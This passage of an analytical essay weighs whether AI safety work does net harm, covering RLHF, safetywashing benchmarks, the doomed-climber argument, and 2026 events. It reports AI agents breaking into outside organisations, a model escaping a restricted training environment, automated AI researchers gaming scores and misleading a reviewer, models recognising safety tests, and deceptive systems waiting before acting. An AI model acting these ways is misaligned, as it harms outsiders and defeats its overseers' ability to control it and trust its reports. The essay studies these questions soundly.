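The critic also thought that a careful company would be a political obstacle, because it needs investors and talented staff and would struggle to attract them if it said loudly that everyone should slow down until their systems were provably safe. The critic complained that AI companies wanted to wait for tests to show danger before anyone acted, whereas most industries have to show that their products are safe. Karnofsky replied that companies often support regulation that slows down their whole industry. AI companies'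 conduct since then has included both pauses and weakened pledges, which gives some support to each view.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

People have argued in more detail about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't easily study how RLHF fails until somebody has made it work, and that more ambitious methods such as AI debate build on it. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

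A critic in the comments thought the effect was far larger. The critic compared the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of that effect. Christiano found this implausible until he learned that the critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion an increase of only 2–5%. He readily accepted an increase of that size. He estimated that it could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT at all. The critic thought that the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and might count for three to five times as much, which would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks.

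They still disagreed about how much of this was due to RLHF, and none of the evidence offered isolates its effect. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, behaved like an assistant, and surprised people who hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. It was trained with the next-best method instead of RLHF, though that is an outsider's guess. Other commenters compared two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, only the second of which used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

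Christiano also wrote, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would pretty obviously have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the benefits.

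Both replies are reasonable, but the first applies to harms as well as benefits. If RLHF would have arrived a year later without Christiano, he deserves credit for a year of extra alignment research and blame for a year of better products. Whether he did harm overall depends on which mattered more. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he thinks losing a week in 2018 did little harm. He also argues that holding back RLHF would have made people underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

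He concedes that if training AI on human judgements can't lead to a workable method of alignment, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF aren't real, which he says would be a pretty powerful argument against it. Somebody who accepts the pessimists' technical case could therefore call RLHF harmful even if they thought it had sped up AI development by only a few weeks, because there would be almost no benefit to offset the harm.

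### Founders who heard the warnings

Warning people about AI may have sped up its development more than any technique did. A critical essay in the magazine Palladium claims that the creation of OpenAI and other leading companies was inspired by people who spread the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, whose author assumes the risk is serious, also states that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

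If this is true, it is probably the strongest case of harm on record, because these companies have led the field. The reply that others would have done the same is also weaker here than for ChatGPT, since far fewer people were trying to build AGI when DeepMind and OpenAI began. But to call the founding of these companies net harmful, one would have to estimate how much later others would have built similar systems and whether they would have cared less about safety. Neither work makes these estimates. Companies founded by people who had never heard the warnings might have arrived years later and spent nothing on alignment.

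The charge also applies partly to the pessimists, since they gave many of the warnings. It doesn't show that alignment research, security or standards do harm today.

### Scores that mislead

Safety work could also do harm by persuading people that a system is safe when it isn't. This could happen when general improvements in ability are presented as progress on safety, a practice that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing". In *Safetywashing*, they investigated which safety benchmarks made this easy.

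They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put them into a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They adjusted every column to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most, and gave model i the score

capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

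This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that the safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as general ability did.

Two common measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. Ordinary tests of ability correlated with each other by 67.5% on average, so the alignment measures behaved much like further tests of ability. Scores on the alignment measures also closely followed the computing power used in training, so a company could raise its score just by training a larger model.

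This is good evidence that some scores can't show whether a company has made any special effort on safety. But if larger models do follow instructions better, users benefit, even though no safety researcher deserves the credit. Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks rather than the decisions people make based on them. Their results would support a charge of harm if somebody released a dangerous system or cut a safety budget because of a good score.

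Later work complicates this picture. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a more capable model may be less safe because it can do more. For instance, GPT-5 could be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Across 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour.

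They also found a benchmark that a useless system could do well on. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide whether each was unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines two things: how many of the model's "unsafe" verdicts are correct, and how many of the unsafe records it catches. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

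In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe without reading it gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The models' safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. The small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. A weak model can therefore look safe on AgentHarm by failing at the task instead of refusing it. On R-Judge, Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that any benchmark is invalid, since the benchmarks measure different things. But someone choosing a model by a single safety score could still be badly misled.

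Their study also shows how easily a small sample can mislead researchers. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64), but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

### Problems that leaders can see

*Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about safety work backfiring, includes Wei Dai's argument that real progress can mislead people too. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and politicians, who are unlikely to allow a system's release until those problems are solved. Other problems are obscure or hard to understand, and leaders may allow a release without solving them. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings the release date closer and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on highly obvious problems does little to reduce existential risk and may increase it.

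His argument depends on leaders waiting until somebody solves the obvious problems, and Christiano doubts that they would wait for a proper solution. Critics of RLHF say that it hides a system's faults and so removes the pressure to fix them more deeply. Christiano answers that companies have many other crude fixes and will use RLHF later if they need it, so leaving an obvious problem unsolved wouldn't gain much time.

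Dai's distinction also suggests that his criticism applies least to research that makes obscure problems obvious. For example, a researcher might show that an apparently well-behaved system is secretly looking for chances to misbehave, which by Dai's reasoning delays release.

### Alignment that works

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks that alignment work may do harm even if it succeeds. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever uses it. He worries about what he calls recipes for ruin, which are cheap, easily made technologies that could kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. An AI that greatly speeds up science could find such recipes sooner. If they exist, it matters little whether an AI or a person uses them.

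A company that aligns its own model doesn't remove this danger, because others can build models without the same restrictions. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents. Meanwhile, alignment makes AI more acceptable to customers and governments, and so more profitable. Nielsen gives RLHF and ChatGPT as his example and expects each new technique to have the same effect.

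Nielsen does not claim that rogue AI is impossible or that control is worthless. He compares alignment to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, which is useful up to a point but harmful as the only goal. He writes that "do what you can" is usually good advice for large problems, but that here it has led technically minded people to work on the part they find tractable. This directly challenges the portfolio view. Nielsen thinks that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

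Nielsen suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. By this test, safety research that makes a company's products more successful looks bad, while better governance and defences against pandemics look good. Todd also lists protection against engineered pandemics as a priority, so a portfolio can include much of what Nielsen wants.

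Most alignment researchers could accept that humanity needs both control of AI and protection against its misuse, and even that achieving one without the other would end badly. Their work would then be incomplete, but it would be net harmful only if it hastened the danger enough to outweigh the lower risk of losing control. If RLHF really hastened the danger by only weeks, Nielsen needs to show either that many other techniques had similar effects or that weeks matter a great deal.

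### The doomed climber

A safety measure can also do harm by preventing small accidents. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but she will still fall eventually. If she falls now she will break a few bones, and if she falls later she may die, so nobody should give her the chalk.

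They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

- AI will certainly suffer a safety failure, for example one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

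If all four premises are true, we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this argument as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. They don't think the argument applies to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

Optimists reject the first premise and say safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. They also argue that near-perfect safety takes precise control, which causing damage doesn't require. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, they add, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

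This makes failure likely over a long enough period, but not certain. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of failing in its first year, and the chance halves every year after that. The yearly chance never reaches zero, yet the chance that AI ever fails is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues would reasonably ask how anyone could keep halving the risk while AI grew more powerful. But their first premise is that failure is certain, so they would have to show that nobody can reduce the risk quickly enough.

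Others reject the second premise because they think people can limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that limiting damage depends on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, just as stopping a ripple in a pond takes much finer control than making one with a stone. They accept that measures that work in both ways might be a great idea, such as handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall.

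The remaining reply, which they call holism, accepts that safety makes the first failure worse but looks at everything that happens afterwards. It comes in three versions:

- People may learn more from a serious failure than from a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety makes things worse on one climb, it will do the same on the next.
- The benefits of AI before the final disaster may outweigh the disaster. They consider this a gamble, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.
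- If disaster is coming anyway, we should still prevent smaller harms on the way. They agree that this case is complicated, but point out that AI which seems safe will attract more money, and the disaster may then come sooner.

They find it naive to think that only a large failure would persuade people to permanently stop developing more powerful AI, but they can't conclusively refute the idea.

### When a small failure prevents a large one

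The doomed-climber argument compares first failures, but a small failure is worth having mainly if it prevents a large one. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose an early AI failure costs 1 unit of harm and a late one costs 100. Without extra safety work, there is an 80% chance of an early failure, and an early failure always stops development. Otherwise development continues, with a 50% chance of a late failure. The expected harm is

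0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10.8

Now suppose safety work cuts the chance of an early failure from 80% to 40%. Development is then three times as likely to continue, and if the chance of a late failure stays at 50%, the expected harm rises to 30.4. The safety work does more good than harm only if it also cuts the chance of a late failure to below about 17%.

This assumes that an early failure always stops development. Governments and companies might instead fix the immediate problem and carry on. The table shows what happens if an early failure stops development only some of the time.

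| Chance that an early failure stops development | Expected harm without the safety work | Expected harm with it, if late failure stays at 50% | Chance of late failure at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.8 | 30.4 | 17% |
| 50% | 30.8 | 40.4 | 38% |
| 10% | 46.8 | 48.4 | 48% |
| 2% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50% |

Safety work that prevents only early failures does net harm if an early failure has more than a 2% chance of stopping development. This low threshold strongly supports the critics, but it assumes that late failures are a hundred times worse than early ones. If early failures rarely stop development, safety work needs to reduce the later danger only slightly to be worthwhile. For example, if an early failure has a 10% chance of stopping development, cutting the chance of late failure from 50% to 48% is enough.

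The argument therefore applies most strongly to methods that improve the behaviour of weak systems but fail on strong ones. The pessimists expect RLHF to be one of these, while Christiano hopes researchers can keep improving such methods as systems become more capable. The argument hardly applies to standards that commit companies to stop development after a serious accident. If an early failure had a 50% chance of stopping development under such standards, instead of 10%, expected harm in the example would fall from 46.8 to 30.8, even if the standards prevented no failures.

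### When nobody knows the sign

Some people doubt that anyone can tell whether safety work helps or harms. Karnofsky is close to this view. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes him as saying that as we learn more about all the relevant considerations, the chance that our actions help will approach "50+ε%", or just above 50%.

In an October 2025 interview that *Quotes* excerpts, Karnofsky applied this to alignment research, the first item in his own playbook. A promising method might draw people away from one that would have worked, or make them think the problem is closer to being solved than it is. Wiblin, his interviewer, added that a group of people could use the method to control an AI more reliably and seize power. Karnofsky also allowed that AI systems might turn out wiser than humans, in which case keeping humans in charge would be a mistake. He thought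 that almost anything people do in AI affects policy, and that most policies centralise or decentralise power, either of which could be bad. Giving a government more options isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office when it uses them.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, described the same tension in November 2025. Some people who worry about extinction want only a few AI companies, because a few can coordinate and are easier to regulate. But if this works, a handful of people end up with a very powerful technology, and she thinks such concentrations of power have historically been very bad.

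Wiblin pointed out that people's views on this depend on how likely they think a loss of control is, and that well-informed people give figures from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose a policy of concentrating AI in a few hands would cut the risk of losing control by a fifth but add 2 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control is 50%, the policy cuts it by 10 points, which outweighs the 2 points added to the risk of dictatorship. If it is 0.1%, the policy cuts it by only 0.02 points and does more harm than good. The policy breaks even at 10%, so two people who agree about its effects could still disagree about whether it is harmful if one puts the risk of losing control above 10% and the other puts it below.

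The 2026 list adds other possible harms. Bad regulation could make things worse, activists could turn people against their own cause, and attempts to control AI systems could make them hostile. Future AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, which would make some ways of controlling them worse than they look. The post's author still thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but holds this view very loosely.

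These considerations are a reason for uncertainty, but they don't show that safety work does harm. If a project has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, its expected benefit is 2% of that amount, which could be large when the survival of humanity is at stake. Karnofsky is cautious because people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are. That should lower their estimate of the benefit, but it doesn't by itself make the estimate negative. He is still excited to work on AI safety and thinks it has a high impact, though he accepts that his own effect may turn out to be negative.

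In *Quotes*, the compiler goes further and doubts that anyone can weigh these effects precisely enough to say, without making an arbitrary call, whether an intervention is good or bad in expectation. If this doubt is justified, nobody can say that leaving the work undone would be better either. That would weaken the case of the critics who were sure that most interventions are net harmful as much as the case of the people who carry them out.

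### Campaigns for a halt

Critics who want to halt AI development have to judge their own campaigns by the same standards. Some of the arguments favour them. Campaigning for a halt doesn't make chatbots more pleasant to use. A halt would also limit how powerful AI becomes before any failure, which would keep the doomed climber near the ground. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might support bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware.

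Campaigns still have to persuade governments that superintelligence is possible and enormously powerful. Palladium's essay argues that this repeats the mistake that helped to create the AI companies. It predicts that once the American government believes AI is the key to the future, the government will develop AI for military purposes, as it has with every powerful new technology of the past hundred years. MIRI hopes to avoid this by convincing politicians that superintelligence would kill its owners too. A similar message has worked at least once on a smaller scale. Nielsen describes how scientists working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed so that immune systems might not recognise them, publicly abandoned the work after studying the danger. But they had much less money and military advantage to give up than an AI developer does.

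The other uncertainties about policy apply to a halt at least as much as to weaker measures. MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China joint control over the largest training runs, which is the kind of concentration Toner worries about. It would also allow attacks on the facilities of countries that refused to comply, which could start the great-power conflict that the 2026 list warns of. Karnofsky thinks it is unusually easy to make enemies in AI policy, because for almost any goal there is a coalition that wants the opposite.

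Even the time gained might be worth less than it seems. Christiano argues that slowing the growth of AI now may make it grow faster later, from a lower level of spending. He would rather have the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. The critic who blamed Anthropic for speeding up the race conceded that smaller companies would use a slowdown to catch up with the leaders. The draft treaty is meant to prevent both problems by limiting chips and research everywhere, so its value depends on countries enforcing those limits until the halt ends.

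## Whether failures come early enough to learn from

Partial measures are much more useful if AI systems fail in visible, survivable ways before one fails in a way that nobody survives. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who later joined OpenAI, gave this as a reason for preferring a playbook to a plan in a comment on Karnofsky's 2023 post. He distinguished disaster, a very bad event, from doom, an irreversible extinction-level catastrophe. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was a disaster, and he argued that it led to arms control, which has so far helped to prevent an all-out nuclear war. He expected that people would get warning from AI disasters before doom, unless AI improved extremely fast.

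He also expected companies to act on such warnings out of self-interest. Uber's self-driving division never really recovered after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Uber sold the division in 2020. The pessimists reply that safety measures have to work on the first critical try. A system might behave well until it is able to take over, and people would then have no chance to learn from its first serious failure.

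Barak had two reasons for thinking that disaster would come before doom. The first is that killing everybody is far harder than killing half of humanity. He suggested that the effort needed to kill all but a fraction p of people grows at least as fast as 1/p. By that rule, leaving 1% of people alive takes at least 50 times as much effort as leaving half alive, and leaving one in a million alive takes at least 500,000 times as much. If so, an AI whose power grew gradually could cause a disaster long before it could cause doom. But the rule may not hold for a weapon that spreads by itself, such as an engineered virus, and an AI could take permanent control without killing most people. An AI that could kill half of humanity might also have good reason to wait until it was more powerful.

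His other reason is that AI systems make too many mistakes to deceive people reliably, so a deceptive system would give itself away. If an algorithm is right two times out of three, running it many times and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error fall exponentially with the number of runs. Making neural networks larger reduces errors much more slowly. Barak said that using k times as much computing power multiplies their error rate by roughly k^(−a), where a is less than 1. If a were 0.5, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% would take 2,500 times as much computing power.

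Karnofsky expected reliability to improve, partly because customers want it. He added that humans are unreliable too, yet some manage to work undercover or carry out coups, because they take more care when the stakes are high and check one another's work. The chance of catching a deceptive system also depends on how often it tries. If developers have a 1% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one in a hundred attempts, but only a 1% chance of catching a system that waits and tries once.

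### What each side should expect to see

If Barak is right, we should expect AI systems to cause real harm while people can still stop them, and developers to notice. Fixes that work on one generation of systems should mostly work on the next. We should also expect companies and governments to make real sacrifices to prevent a repeat, and AI to improve slowly enough to give them time to do so.

The pessimists agree that weak systems fail visibly and that developers can fix the failures they see. But they expect the fixes to stop working on much stronger systems, and companies to patch the visible problem and carry on. So we can learn little about who is right from good behaviour by weak systems. We can learn more from failures that developers missed, from attempts to use weaker systems to fix stronger ones, and from what companies gave up after something went wrong.

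Warnings also help only if people act on them. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a clear warning and a 10% chance that people would then respond well enough, and that catastrophe follows in every other case. Humanity then has an 8% chance of surviving. Making the warning certain would raise this to 10%, while doubling the chance of a good response would raise it to 16%.

### Fixing failures that developers know about

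Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI systems can do some alignment research. Two of the three work at Anthropic, whose models served as the researchers. The team chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents, and a small, openly available model that showed each one. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, wrote it up, and used it to train the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the copies read one another's results before trying again.

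For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline)

A model that started at 40% and rose to 70% would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. The AI researchers tried to raise the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) of the shares closed across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the AI researchers couldn't do well by correcting a fault on only some of the benchmarks.

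For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and for almost every fault they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations of one to five turns. When the AI researchers worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a like-for-like comparison.

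In one experiment closer to the pessimists' worry, a weaker system worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is the kind of help Karnofsky hopes to get from early AI systems. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index, and the pessimists expect trouble when the gap is large.

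A monitor, which was also Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed 1,601 attempts by the AI researchers and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an AI researcher resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases involved more than one of these). None of the reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their AI researchers didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or choose only flattering results.

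The study supports Christiano's hope that people can learn about alignment from weak systems, at least for faults that somebody has already described and can measure. An AI researcher has nothing to work on when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to appear only during days of independent work, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then keep improving but fall behind capability. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

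Tests mislead developers if the system recognises them. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a December 2026 summary on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. In their work on the larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model better at recognising tests. That stops a fix from adding to the problem, but the model may already have been good at recognising tests.

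### The break-ins of 2026

In early 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing.

In July, OpenAI announced its AI had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar disclosures over the following two months. Anthropic said its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed one break-in by its Muse model, and Google disclosed three by Gemini. METR published its own investigation of the Hugging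 Face incident on 26 August (METR, *Featured Research*).

These are warning shots, though far smaller than the disasters Barak had in mind. Outsiders suffered real intrusions, everyone survived, and the public found out. But people noticed some of the failures late or by chance. Hugging Face detected its intruder about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Google disclosed its May break-ins in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. When AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce thought their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently say whose agents they were.

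So a survivable failure can go unexplained for months, and by then the company may be running a stronger system. This delay is a reason to fund monitoring and outside investigation, both of which belong in Karnofsky's portfolio. A pessimist could also point out that these systems were not trying to stay hidden until they could win.

The incidents show that AI systems can go beyond the limits of a task and harm outsiders, but not that any system had the goal of taking over. The Google and Meta break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities, and Meta blamed a configuration error by the firm running the test. Such incidents are still worrying in a company that plans to give AI systems more work and less supervision.

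### How much time a warning would leave

A warning is less useful if AI improves a lot before anyone can act on it. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

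The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The company's score rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

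*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model guessed that it made them 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, and one person can work much faster without the whole company doing so.

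Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

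An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, not just to double. At double the old pace, what used to be a year's progress takes six months. If the pace then stays constant, ten years' worth takes five years. If each successive year's worth instead takes 20% less time than the one before, because better AI systems do better research, ten years' worth takes about 27 months, and any amount of progress, up to some physical or practical limit, takes less than 30 months. If each year's worth takes 20% longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries run out, ten years' worth takes about 13 years.

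METR's measurement doesn't show which of these lies ahead, since it compares one period with an earlier one. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of those limits several times during the investigation and is not confident about them. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully automate their own improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

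Even a steady doubling of the pace of AI progress leaves less time to learn from failures. If it would have taken two years at the old pace to get from a system that can cause a disaster to one that can cause doom, people now have one year to respond. Alignment research may speed up too, as the results from Chen and colleagues suggest, but passing laws and negotiating treaties probably won't speed up as much.

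### What the companies gave up

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). On 20 September one of its research models got out of a restricted training environment. The company then paused training again, this time for its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour.

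Barak could fairly say he predicted this: a failure embarrassed OpenAI, and the company gave up time and a product launch. The pessimists could say that the August response did not prevent the September escape. Both are right about the facts. OpenAI survived its mistake and got another chance, but the pessimists think there will be no other chance once a system can take over.

Anthropic's delay is a different kind of evidence because no particular failure prompted it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He promised to extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he calls six weeks substantial because American AI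 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The company moved dozens of engineers from building new capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading is weak evidence of the financial effect of caution.

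Six weeks is short compared with the acceleration METR measured. A company that works at twice its old pace for 46 weeks of the year still makes nearly 1.8 years of progress, even if it does nothing in the other six.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. He says the company may lengthen the wait over time. A competitor that doesn't wait would gain an advantage with each new model, so the difference between 14 days and 90 gives a rough idea of how much caution a leading company thinks it can exercise alone without falling behind.

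### Whether loose standards changed behaviour

Karnofsky claims that even loose, voluntary rules push companies towards caution. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of this claim because the company has weakened the policy by dropping its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally.

The policy still produced reports that outsiders could criticise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the danger of automating AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey cited as evidence had problems with its sample size and how its questions were framed.

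In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the report's private version, which METR was allowed to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers would have learned more from "about two".

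METR then published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic announced its delay.

The order of events fits Karnofsky's account, in which a loose rule creates a job for auditors, who then cause problems for the company. METR was not lenient. But Amodei had already called on 12 September, before METR finished its work, for the industry to slow down, and the summer's break-ins had put pressure on every company, so nobody can say how much of the delay the policy caused.

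The record supports a limited version of Karnofsky's claim. Loose standards gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had, and may have contributed to a short delay. They did not stop Anthropic from removing its strongest promise or censoring the evidence about its speed. They have not yet been tested on a company that believes it is about to win the race, which is the case the pessimists care about most.

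Amodei apparently doesn't expect voluntary rules to be enough either. He wrote that only putting the rules into law would get widespread compliance. He wants American law to require risk assessments before each new training run, testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators inside the companies. Regulators could block a model whose safety measures were inadequate for its abilities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

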